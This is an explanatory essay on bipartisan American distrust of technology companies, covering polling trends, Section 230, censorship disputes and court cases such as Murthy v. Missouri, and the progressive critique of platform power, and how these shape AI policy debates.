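# Why the American Left and Right Both Distrust the Technology Industry, and What That Has Done to AI Policy

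## How trust in technology firms fell

Distrust of large technology companies is one of the few political attitudes that American Republicans and Democrats share. The usual targets are Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), Google, Microsoft, Amazon, X (formerly Twitter) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), whose businesses include social media, search, cloud computing and AI models. Supporters of both parties grew more suspicious of these companies between about 2016 and 2026, for reasons that only partly overlap. Many conservatives believe that the companies suppress conservative speech. Many progressives object that a few companies hold enormous economic and political power without being accountable for it. Both complaints took shape before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and both now influence the debate over AI.

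### Congress, the states and Section 230

Any national law on technology firms in the next two years will need support from both parties. The House of Representatives and the Senate must pass the same text. A simple majority is enough in the House, but in the Senate, 60 of the 100 members must agree to end debate before most bills can reach a final vote, so 41 senators can block a bill. Certain tax and spending bills are the main exception. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. The president can also veto a bill, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027, but Donald Trump, a Republican, can still veto bills.

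States can also pass their own laws, unless the Constitution or a federal law prevents it. Texas and Florida, for example, restricted platforms' ability to moderate posts by viewpoint, and the Supreme Court raised serious constitutional concerns about those laws in 2024, according to the polling firm Change Research (2026).

Content moderation, the subject of those two laws, means a platform's decisions to remove, label, demote or allow what users post, and to suspend accounts. Software does most of the sorting by checking posts against the company's rules, and human reviewers take some of the harder cases. Demotion is the least visible measure because the post stays up while the ranking algorithm, which chooses what each user sees, shows it to fewer people. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, restricts governments but not private companies, so a platform may delete a lawful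 post that officials could not order it to delete.

Section 230, a provision that Congress passed in 1996, gives the companies further protection. A New York court had held in 1995 that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. That reasoning put services that moderated posts at greater legal risk than those that did not, and Section 230 removed this disadvantage. A site does not count as the publisher of what its users write, so the victim of a defamatory post can sue the user but not the site. Nor is a site liable for removing, in good faith, material that it finds objectionable. These protections do not cover federal crimes, copyright claims or, since 2018, some claims over sex trafficking. Progressive critics mostly attack the protection for what sites leave up, while conservative critics mostly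 attack the protection for what sites take down, so politicians who both call for reform of Section 230 can want opposite changes.

### The polling record

The longest record of public opinion on the industry comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. Since 2010, Pew has asked Americans whether various institutions have a positive or negative effect on the way things are going in the country. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 140 January 2024 Final Topline* (2024) contains the full series. Technology companies were among the best-liked institutions on the list in 2010, when 68% of adults rated them positively, close to the 71% for small business. Technology companies' positive rating was 71% in 2015 but had fallen to 50% by July 2019.

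That was a larger fall than most other institutions suffered. Over the same four years, colleges lost 13 points and churches 9, while the already low ratings of banks and large corporations barely changed. Negative views of technology companies nearly doubled, from 17% to 33%. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact* (2019), 54% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans, including independents who lean towards each party, viewed the companies positively, after similar declines in both parties. The series has no data between autumn 2015 and July 2019, so it cannot show whether the drop came before or after the 2016 election, or whether it followed a particular scandal.

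Pew then moved the question from the telephone to an online panel, and the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The first online reading was 58%, eight points above the last telephone reading, taken less than three weeks earlier. Opinion had not risen that much in so short a time. On the telephone, 13% of people had volunteered that the effect was mixed or neither good nor bad. The online results have no such category, and both the positive and the negative shares were higher.

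| Year | Technology companies' effect is positive, by telephone (%) | The same, online (%) | Government should regulate them more (%) | Government should regulate them less (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 68 | – | – | – |
| 2012 | 70 | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 71 | – | – | – |
| 2018 | – | – | 51 | 9 |
| 2019 | 50 | 58 | – | – |
| 2020 | – | – | 47 | 11 |
| 2021 | – | 52 | 56 | 9 |
| 2022 | – | 49 | 44 | 20 |
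| 2024 | – | 53 | 51 | 16 |

The online series fell to 49% in 2022 and recovered slightly to 53% in January 2024, its latest reading. Republicans accounted for almost all of that movement. According to Pew Research Center's *From Businesses and Banks to Colleges and Churches* (2024), the Republican share fell from 58% in 2019 to 38% in 2021 and then rose to 49%, while the Democratic share hardly changed and stood at 58%. Technology companies were still viewed far more favorably than banks (37%) or large corporations (29%). By early 2024 the industry had lost its special standing and become one more big business with mixed reviews, though its reputation had not collapsed.

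Newer polls use different questions and show more negative results. The polling company Gallup asks people each year how much confidence they have in various institutions. Its *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (2026) found that 20% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, down from 32% in 2020, when Gallup added them to its list, and the lowest figure since. The share with very little or no confidence rose from 32% to 41% in one year. Some of this reflects low confidence in institutions generally, since the 14 that Gallup has tracked longest average only 27%, but no other institution in the 2026 poll had as large a rise in the share with very little or no confidence.

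In Pew's latest measure, from November 2026, 33% of adults had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's interest, according to *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026). Only 4% had a great deal of confidence in them, and 22% had none. Elected officials stood at 32%, according to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), a local news site's account of the full results. With a margin of error of 2.6 points, the two groups tied for last place, though Ludwig described confidence in technology leaders as lower than in the other groups surveyed.

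The parties have also switched positions on which trusts technology companies more. *How Trust in America's Institutions Is Shifting in 2025* (Morning Consult, 2025) found that Democrats were only 4 points more likely than Republicans to trust Silicon Valley in September 2025, down from 15 points in 2023. By 2026 technology companies had a better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats, according to The Harris Poll (2026), which partly credits the Trump administration's embrace of AI. Gallup also found Republicans more confident than Democrats. Partisans seem to judge the companies partly by which side the companies appear to be on.

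Support for regulating technology firms has followed a different path from trust in them. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 142 Topline* (2024) shows that the share of adults who want more regulation was 51% in 2018, 56% in 2021, 44% in 2022 and 51% again in February 2024. The share who want less regulation rose from 9% to 16% between 2018 and 2024.

Conservative Republicans drove much of the swing. In one year the share who wanted more regulation fell from 59% to 35%, and the share who wanted less rose from 11% to 36%, according to the news-comparison site AllSides in *Support for more regulation of tech companies has declined in U.S.* (2022). Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president during both surveys, so a change of government cannot explain the drop. The 2022 survey opened on the day Twitter agreed to sell itself to Elon Musk, whom many conservatives expected to loosen its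 rules, which may be part of the reason.

### Distrust of the firm, the technology and the regulator

A low trust figure can reflect several beliefs. Respondents may think that the people who run a company will not do what is right, that the product itself is harmful whoever makes it, or that the government would not regulate the company or the product competently or fairly. In surveys, some people hold one of these beliefs without the others, and each belief has different consequences for policy.

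By 2018, many Americans thought technology companies had benefited them but did not trust them. Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Technology Companies* (2018) found that 74% of adults thought the major firms and their products had done more good than bad in their own lives, but only 28% trusted the firms to do what is right most of the time or always. People still like much of the technology. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 72% of adult citizens said the internet had a positive effect on their own life and 65% said the same of smartphones, but only 35% said so of social media and 30% of AI. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) found that 79% of registered voters felt they control technology and 20% that it controls them, the same split as nearly thirty years earlier. A general fear of technology therefore does not seem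 to explain the companies' loss of trust.

Distrust of the government is nearly as common as distrust of the firms. *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* (2026), from Washington University in St. Louis, found that between 17% and 20% of Americans trusted the federal government most of the time or just about always from May 2025 to March 2026. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey about data centres, the buildings full of servers that train and run AI models. In that survey, 71% of Americans did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society on that issue, and 59% did not trust the national government at all, so at least three in ten trusted neither at all. Most respondents still thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats and 68% of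 Republicans.

On social media, by contrast, Change Research found in November and December 2025 that 56% of adults opposed a government role in overseeing or regulating the major platforms and 32% favoured one. Yet *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that 69% of adults told Pew in June 2026 that social media companies have too much power and influence in politics. The two samples differ, but if they are roughly comparable, at least a quarter of the public thinks the platforms are too powerful and does not want the government to oversee them. These views are consistent, because rules about data centres concern electricity and land, whereas rules about social media may let officials influence what people can say, and a voter who dislikes Meta may dislike that even more.

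Trust in the regulator also depends on which party is in office. The Washington University researchers found that Republicans consistently trusted the federal government more than Democrats did during Trump's second term. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reported the same reversal on AI, with Democrats now more likely than Republicans to doubt the government's ability to regulate it ("GOP" means the Republican Party). This is a problem for anyone who wants a lasting law, because the party that most wants regulation may be the one that least trusts the officials who would carry it out.

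Shared distrust is low trust in the same companies among supporters of both parties, whether or not they have the same reasons. Issue polarisation is the two parties moving towards opposite positions on a policy. Both increased between 2020 and 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (2024) reports that the share of Democrats who thought social media companies had too much power in politics rose from 63% to 74%, closer to the Republican share, which changed little and stood at 84%. Over the same period, the parties diverged on regulation. In 2020, 48% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats wanted more regulation of the major technology firms. By 2024, it was 45% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats, a 15-point gap that is modest by American standards.

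In June 2026, 71% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats thought social media companies were too powerful, according to *Most Americans say social media companies have too much political power* (2026). Both figures were lower than in 2024. Despite their supporters' similar views, the parties do not agree on what to do about these companies.

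## The conservative complaint of censorship

Many Republicans distrust technology firms mainly because they believe the firms silence conservatives. At first they complained of unfair treatment by private companies. Later they claimed that federal officials had pushed the companies to remove lawful speech, a more serious charge because the First Amendment restricts the government but not private firms.

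### The moderation disputes of 2016 to 2021

The first dispute to draw national attention concerned Trending, a box on Facebook that listed popular news topics. In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published claims by former contractors that the list's editors had kept out topics popular with conservative readers, including the Conservative Political Action Conference and Mitt Romney, the 2012 Republican presidential nominee. John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Facebook for an explanation. The company replied that, according to its own review, the editors had approved liberal and conservative topics at almost identical rates, though it could not rule out improper decisions by individuals. Later that year Facebook replaced the editors with software.

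The next case did the companies more damage. On 14 October 2020, about three weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post, a conservative tabloid, published emails from a laptop it said belonged to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate. Facebook showed the story to fewer people while it waited for fact-checkers to review it. Twitter stopped users from sharing the link and locked the newspaper's account, saying the emails broke its rule against distributing hacked material. The Post had traced the files to a laptop left at a repair shop, and Twitter had no proof of a hack. Within two days Twitter changed the rule, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said blocking the link had been wrong. The New York Times and The Washington Post verified some of the emails in 2022.

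Twitter closed Donald Trump's account on 8 January 2021, two days after his supporters stormed the Capitol, and Facebook and YouTube suspended him too. According to AllSides' *Republicans, Democrats at odds over social media companies banning Trump* (2021), which reprints Pew's findings, the companies believed that his posts broke their terms of use and that his rhetoric could lead to more violence. Pew found that 58% of adults supported the bans, with a sharp split between the parties. Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its decisions, later agreed that a suspension was justified but criticised Facebook for making it indefinite, a penalty its rules did not include.

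Many conservatives objected as much to the power of a handful of executives to cut off a sitting president from millions of followers as to their reason for using it. Within days, Apple and Google also removed Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it, which took it offline. Parler was one of the places users had gone when they disliked the larger platforms' rules, as defenders of those platforms had often argued they could. The companies said Parler did too little about threats of violence.

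During the pandemic, platforms also removed claims that contradicted the health authorities. In February 2021 Facebook began deleting posts that claimed the virus was man-made. It stopped in late May, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin. That same week, President Biden told intelligence agencies to examine whether the virus came from an infected animal or a laboratory accident. Facebook's rule did not cover every version of the laboratory theory, since a virus can escape from a laboratory without having been engineered. Still, for more than three months the company had deleted posts on a question that the government came to treat as open.

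The best-known people in the conservative case are three scientists, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Martin Kulldorff of Harvard and Sunetra Gupta of Oxford. Their Great Barrington Declaration, published in October 2020, argued that governments should protect the old and the vulnerable and let people at low risk live normally. Many public-health experts thought the plan dangerous. Francis Collins, who ran the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, privately urged colleagues to publish a devastating rebuttal. In 2021 Facebook briefly took down the declaration's page, and YouTube removed a video in which the three scientists discussed the pandemic with Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, because of remarks about masks for children. Twitter labelled one of Kulldorff's posts on vaccination misleading. All three were qualified scientists, and their disagreement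 with official policy was partly about values, such as how to weigh the harm of closed schools, which fact-checkers could not settle.

The restrictions on the New York Post story and on claims that the virus was man-made are the complaint's strongest examples, because the companies later reversed both. Trump's suspension is a weaker example because it followed violence. None of these disputes, taken alone, involves the government, so conservatives rely on a different set of documents to argue that it played a part.

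### Evidence of government pressure

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he gave Matt Taibbi, Bari Weiss and other writers access to the company's internal messages. They began publishing their findings that December as the Twitter Files. In the messages, employees argued over whether the hacked-material rule covered the New York Post story. The files also showed that Twitter could limit an account's reach without telling its owner, and that it had put Bhattacharya on a list that kept his posts out of its trending topics. The FBI had regularly sent Twitter lists of accounts it thought broke the company's rules.

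The Twitter Files are better evidence of secretive moderation than of government orders. Taibbi wrote that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the laptop decision, and that in 2020 Twitter had received requests from both the Trump White House and the Biden campaign. Even so, critics came to cite the Files regularly. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Weingarten (2025) cited them, along with a lawsuit and several House reports, as evidence of a "censorship industrial complex", the critics' name for a supposed network of agencies, researchers and companies that polices speech.

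Stronger evidence came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in an August 2024 letter to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Zuckerberg says Biden White House pressured Facebook over some COVID-19 content* (2024), he wrote that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta for months in 2021 to take down posts about COVID-19, including humour and satire, and that the pressure was wrong. He also said Meta had erred in suppressing the New York Post story. PBS News' *Zuckerberg says the White House pressured Facebook to 'censor' some COVID-19 content* adds that he promised to push back against similar demands. Mace (2024), a Republican member of the House, quoted the letter in urging the White House to stop any such pressure.

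Defenders of the Biden administration rely on Zuckerberg's statement in the same letter that "ultimately, it was our decision whether or not to take content down." Emails that Jordan's committee obtained make that statement harder to take at face value. In July 2021 Nick Clegg, a senior Facebook executive, asked why the company had removed the claim that Covid-19 was man-made instead of demoting or labelling it. A colleague answered that the company had been under pressure from the administration and others to do more, and that it should not have removed the claim.

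The committee's Republican majority reached a broader conclusion in the House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), alleging that the White House had coerced Facebook, Google and Amazon into censoring books, videos and posts. Its main evidence is that by the end of 2021 Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had all changed their policies in ways that responded directly to the administration's criticism. That sequence shows influence, but whether it shows coercion depends on what officials threatened, if anything, and on whether the companies would have made the changes anyway.

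### Persuasion, coercion and *Murthy v. Missouri*

Lawyers call this kind of informal pressure jawboning, in which officials press a company to do what they could not lawfully order. The *jawboning* archive at Techdirt, a technology-policy blog often critical of Republican claims about censorship, explains that officials may try to persuade a company to remove speech, since arguing is itself political speech, but may not coerce the company. The rule goes back to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors were legally free to ignore the lists, but the Supreme Court held that the implied threat made the lists a system of censorship.

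Conservatives apply this reasoning to the platforms. Facebook doesn't violate the Constitution by moderating posts on its own. But if an official threatens to punish Facebook unless it deletes a post, the deletion is in effect the government's act. The alleged threat was that platforms would lose their protection under Section 230. In July 2021 Biden accused platforms of "killing people" by carrying vaccine misinformation, and days later a White House official said that the administration was reviewing the law. Louisiana's attorney general, Liz Murrill, argued in *Consent Decree Marks Final Defeat of 'Orwellian' Biden 'Censorship Regime'* (O'Neil, 2026) that threatening something the companies "hold very dear" was enough. Her argument is weakened by the fact that only Congress can repeal Section 230, and that politicians of both parties had been calling for changes to it for years.

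In 2022, Missouri and Louisiana filed a lawsuit called *Missouri v. Biden*, alleging that federal officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19, the laptop story and the 2020 election. Their co-plaintiffs included Bhattacharya, Kulldorff, the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty, the activist Jill Hines and Jim Hoft, who runs the website Gateway Pundit. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* reports that the suit uncovered more than 20,000 pages of documents. In July 2023 a federal judge, Terry Doughty, ordered many officials to stop such pressure while the case continued. An appeals court narrowed the order but upheld much of it, and found that "unrelenting pressure" had probably led to the suppression of millions of posts.

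The Supreme Court reversed that order in June 2024, by six votes to three, in *Murthy v. Missouri*. It did not decide whether the pressure was lawful, because it found that the plaintiffs lacked standing. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. Anyone who wants an order against future conduct must also show a substantial risk of future harm. According to *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* (DiResta, 2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion held that most of the plaintiffs could not trace particular removals to any message from an official. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often used their own judgement. Hines came closest to linking past restrictions to the government, but could not show that she was likely to suffer more of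 them. Barrett added that many of the trial judge's factual findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous".

Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissented. They complained that the ruling left the officials' campaign as "an attractive model for future officials", in a passage quoted by the Standing for Freedom Center, a conservative campaign group. Their worry has some force, because a user whose post disappears rarely learns why, and a platform that gives in to pressure has little reason to admit it. People harmed by such pressure may therefore seldom be able to prove the link. The majority answered that a court cannot restrain officials across much of the government on suspicion alone.

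The case then went back to Doughty, who allowed the plaintiffs to seek more evidence on standing. They had not got far when Trump returned to office, and the defendant became an administration that agreed with them. The two sides signed a settlement on 23 March 2026. The *Consent Decree* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Surgeon General's office and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from threatening social media companies with punishment to get protected speech removed. It also bars them from directing or vetoing moderation decisions. The ban lasts ten years and covers Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, but it protects only the plaintiffs' own posts. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is false. If an agency breaks the terms, the court can order it to withdraw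 the offending statement but can do little else.

Bhattacharya and Kulldorff had left the lawsuit by then because both had taken jobs in the health department they were suing. Bhattacharya had become director of the National Institutes of Health, the post Collins once held.

Republican officials presented the settlement as proof of censorship. According to the Office of Sen. Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), the settlement "concludes" that the federal government censored Americans. Schmitt had filed the case as Missouri's attorney general. But the parties agreed that nobody should treat the decree as evidence or as an admission about any allegation. DiResta notes that two of the three subjects in the suit, the laptop story and the 2020 election, predate Biden's presidency, and that the government no longer wanted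 to win. She is not a neutral observer because she used to work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that conservatives accuse of helping to censor them, but the wording of the decree supports her account. After four years of litigation, no court has made a final ruling on whether the Biden administration violated the First Amendment.

### The Texas and Florida laws

In 2021, Texas and Florida tried to limit what the platforms could remove. Florida barred large platforms from banning candidates for office, with fines of up to $250,000 a day. Texas prohibited platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Both states also required the companies to explain their decisions to users.

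Supporters of these laws compare platforms to telephone companies, which must carry every call whatever the caller's politics. They use the comparison to reconcile the laws with the Missouri lawsuit, in which the same political movement argued that government should keep out of moderation. In their view, requiring a dominant carrier to be neutral increases speech, while official pressure to delete posts reduces it. Justice Thomas had suggested the comparison in an April 2021 opinion. The platforms reply that a social media feed consists of choices about what to show and how to rank it, which telephone companies do not make about calls.

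Two industry trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, challenged both laws. One appeals court blocked most of Florida's, and another upheld Texas's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024) the Supreme Court set aside both rulings. The groups had asked the courts to strike down the laws entirely, which requires comparing their lawful and unlawful applications, but neither appeals court had considered how the laws might apply to services such as direct messaging or online marketplaces.

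Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also gave the lower courts guidance unfavorable to the states. She wrote that Facebook or YouTube engages in expression, much as a newspaper editor does, when it selects and orders posts for its main feed according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere simply to get a better balance of views. Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch agreed with the result but regarded that part as non-binding. The case returned to the lower courts, so the laws survived, but the provisions that most conservatives cared about were left in serious doubt.

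Together, the two 2024 rulings protect a platform's freedom to moderate as it chooses and leave users with few ways to prove that officials interfered. The First Amendment doesn't help a conservative who believes the companies are biased of their own accord, and anyone who blames the government needs direct evidence of its involvement, such as an email.

### Federal action since 2025

Trump made the complaint official policy on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In Executive Order 14149 he declared that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights", often through coercive pressure on social media companies, and told the attorney general to investigate and recommend remedies. Two weeks earlier Meta had announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its content rules. Trump had sued Meta, Twitter and YouTube over his suspensions,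 and during 2025 the three companies agreed to pay about $60 million in total to settle the suits.

In April 2026 the administration also settled a suit by two conservative publications, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, and the state of Texas. According to DiResta, they argued that the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, had funded or promoted firms that also rated American news sites for reliability, and that poor ratings had cost the publications advertising. The department had denied ever backing tools aimed at Americans, and no court tested the argument. Until 2036, the settlement bars the department from funding or promoting tools for suppressing or "fact-checking" Americans' lawful speech. In May the Justice Department (2026) settled with Alex Berenson, a journalist and critic of COVID-19 vaccines whom Twitter had banned in 2021.

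In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, invited the public to report how platforms had banned users or limited their reach, and asked whether the firms had broken their own terms or colluded. This avoids part of the difficulty in *Moody*, because a company can be liable for deceiving customers or fixing terms with rivals whatever its political views. In April 2026 the FTC (2026) and a coalition of states took action against what the FTC called collusion among the largest advertising agencies. By August the commission was considering a lawsuit against YouTube over its removal of users' videos, according to MediaPost's *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation* (2026). Such a suit would raise the question in *Moody* more directly, because YouTube would argue that the government was punishing it for its editorial choices.

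Critics accuse the Trump administration of doing what it condemns. Techdirt's *andrew ferguson* archive, named after the FTC's chairman, lists several examples. Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters before ABC took the comedian Jimmy Kimmel off the air in September 2025. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, got Apple and Meta to remove apps and groups she disliked, and Techdirt reports that a court found a First Amendment violation. Anyone who thinks Biden's officials crossed the line by berating Facebook in private would have to apply the same test to these officials, who acted in public. Some members of Congress accept this. In June 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act to protect speech from government pressure. Mike Masnick, Techdirt's editor, thought the bill was good and predicted that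 the administration would face a series of lawsuits if it passed.

### How many people believe it

Pew Research Center has asked several times how likely it is that social media companies intentionally censor political views they find objectionable. The table gives the share who answered "very" or "somewhat" likely, from Fortune's *72% of Americans Say Facebook and Twitter Actively Censor Political Views* (2018), Axios' *Most Americans think social media platforms censor political viewpoints* (2020) and Pew's 2024 survey. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

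| Year | All adults (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 72 | 85 | 62 |
| 2020 | 73 | 90 | 59 |
| 2022 | 77 | – | 66 |
| 2024 | 83 | 93 | 74 |

Republican belief in censorship was already so high in 2020 that it had little room to grow, and it held steady between 2022 and 2024. Nearly all the later growth came from Democrats, who became more suspicious after Musk bought Twitter. Republicans were still more certain in 2024, when 66% of them thought censorship very likely, compared with 25% of Democrats. The parties also disagree about which side the firms favour. In the same survey, 71% of Republicans thought major technology firms favoured liberal views, up from 64% in 2018, while 50% of Democrats, the largest group, thought the firms treated both sides equally. Another 25% of Democrats thought the firms favoured conservatives, up from 16%.

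Pew's newest survey on the subject, published in September 2026, used a different question, so its results cannot be added to the table. *How Americans think about censorship of news in the U.S* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that substantial shares of adults think the government, news organisations and social media companies intentionally keep news from reaching the public. This shows that suspicion goes well beyond the platforms.

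These figures all measure belief, and many people who believe that platforms censor are unsure what the Constitution forbids. Fewer than half of Americans know that the First Amendment does not require Facebook to let everyone speak freely on its pages, according to IGC (2026), a civics institute at Florida State University that drew on national surveys from 2021 to 2023. A voter who thinks any deletion violates the First Amendment will see a violation in each of the disputes above, whether or not a government official was behind it.

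Public support for government restrictions on false information has fallen slightly, moving toward the conservative position. In a 2025 Pew survey, 51% of adults said the government should restrict false information online even if this limited freedom of information, down from 55% in an earlier survey (Calvert, 2025, *Declining Support for Policing Online Falsities Buttresses an Executive Order*). About half the public still supports something close to what the executive order condemns.

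### The lesson drawn for AI

Republicans who accept this history expect AI to repeat it on a larger scale. A social media company chooses among posts other people have written, and a determined reader can often find a deleted argument elsewhere. A chatbot writes the answer itself, and its user may never learn what it left out. If people come to rely on a few chatbots for news and advice, the companies that train those chatbots, and any officials who can pressure those companies, will have more influence over opinion than a platform's moderators had. Many conservatives also claim chatbots already lean left.

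*Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, by Harriet Hageman, a Republican member of the House from Wyoming, explicitly connects the complaint of censorship to AI. McFarland (2026), in *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends*, credits the pandemic censorship controversies with bringing her to prominence. Hageman points to federal grants from the National Science Foundation to university and non-profit teams working on AI tools to detect misinformation, which her House subcommittee described as tools for censoring speech "at scale". Her concern here is with systems that judge other people's posts, a narrower problem than control of what a chatbot writes, although she regards both as parts of one effort.

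The argument against safety rules follows from the one about jawboning. A regulator that can license, investigate or fine an AI company can pressure it over speech without issuing a formal order. If the law also tells the regulator to reduce "misinformation" or "bias", officials will have to decide which answers count as false or unfair. According to *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, from the Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman, the Trump administration asked Congress in March 2026 both to stop agencies from coercing AI providers to alter content for partisan ends and to give citizens a way to seek redress. Hageman's Preventing AI Censorship Act is meant to do both.

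This reasoning is much stronger against some rules than others. A duty to remove misleading answers about vaccines would again involve officials in judging what can be said about them, as in 2021. But supporters of safety laws mostly have narrower rules in mind, such as duties to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or to report the theft of a model. These rules involve no judgement about political opinion.

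Conservatives reply that agencies expand the narrow powers they are given, and their main example is CISA, which Congress created in 2018, with support from both parties, to protect computer networks and other infrastructure. During the 2020 election, the agency passed reports of false claims about voting to the platforms. A Senate Commerce Committee paper describes CISA as having become an "unaccountable censorship agency" under Biden, and urges members of Congress to remember it when they consider new bodies to regulate AI. CISA's work with the platforms in 2020 took place under Trump, which complicates the charge against Biden. But it helps the wider argument, because it suggests that an agency can drift into judging speech under a president of either party.

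## The progressive complaint of unaccountable power

Progressives believe that officials barely control technology firms, whereas many conservatives fear that officials will use the firms to control speech. In the years after 2016, progressives complained that the companies' products were harmful and that their monopolies let them ignore the harm. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and especially after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, many Democrats also complained that the companies' owners had allied themselves with the government that was supposed to oversee them.

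### Russian posts, Cambridge Analytica and Facebook's internal research

During the 2016 campaign the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg with ties to the Kremlin, paid staff to pose as Americans online. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* found that the agency's posts almost always favoured Trump over Hillary Clinton, although most concerned race, immigration and gun rights rather than the candidates. The agency targeted African Americans more than any other group. Early press coverage concentrated on its Facebook advertisements, which cost only about $100,000 over two years. Its unpaid output was far larger, with more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets.

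The Russian posts reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, Courthouse News reported, though that figure includes people who may have scrolled past a single post. Researchers dispute whether the campaign changed any votes, but progressives concluded that, either way, the companies could not be left to police themselves. Days after the election, Mark Zuckerberg dismissed as "a pretty crazy idea" the suggestion that fake news on Facebook had influenced it, and the senators later had to rely largely on the companies to identify the Russian accounts. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, concluded that "we cannot expect social media companies to take adequate precautions on their own," according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media* (2019). Richard Burr, its Republican chairman, accepted the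 same findings but thanked the industry for its cooperation.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in March 2018, made the complaint personal for ordinary users. Fortune (2019) reported that a researcher had created a personality quiz on Facebook and passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that Trump's 2016 campaign hired. About 270,000 people installed the quiz app. But Facebook at the time let apps collect information about users' friends too, so the firm ended up with data on as many as 87 million people, according to Free Press' *Facebook's FTC Settlement Falls Short of the Oversight Needed to Stop Abuses* (2019).

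Facebook had already agreed to a 2012 FTC order that barred it from misleading people about their privacy. According to the FTC (2019), Facebook removed a warning about data sharing with friends' apps from its main privacy page four months after the order took effect. Someone who chose the strictest settings still had to find a separate page to stop the sharing. Facebook announced in 2014 that it would end the practice, but the FTC alleged that it continued for some apps until at least June 2018.

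Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle with the FTC, the largest penalty any company had paid for violating consumers' privacy but little more than a month of its 2018 revenue. The FTC's three Republicans approved the settlement and its two Democrats voted against it. Rohit Chopra, one of the Democrats, objected that it left in place the financial incentives that had led to the violations. Free Press, a progressive media-policy group, also thought the oversight was too weak. The terms are still in dispute. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta told a federal judge in 2026 that the court, not the FTC, has authority over the settlement.

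Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager working on political misinformation, and in 2021 she gave internal documents to the press, Congress and financial regulators. Much of her criticism concerned engagement-based ranking. Facebook's software estimates how likely a user is to like, share or comment on each available post, gives each kind of reaction a weight and puts the highest-scoring posts first. From 2018 a comment counted for much more than a like. Angry posts attract many comments, and Facebook's researchers warned that the formula rewarded outrage. John Thune, a Republican, questioned her about this ranking at her Senate hearing, as CNN's *Facebook Whistleblower Testifies Before Senate* (2021) records.

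Other documents concerned Instagram, including an internal slide from 2019 which stated that the app made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that for the 11 other problems in the survey, more of the affected girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Zuckerberg also said the claim that the company promoted anger for profit was illogical, because advertisers do not want their ads beside angry posts.

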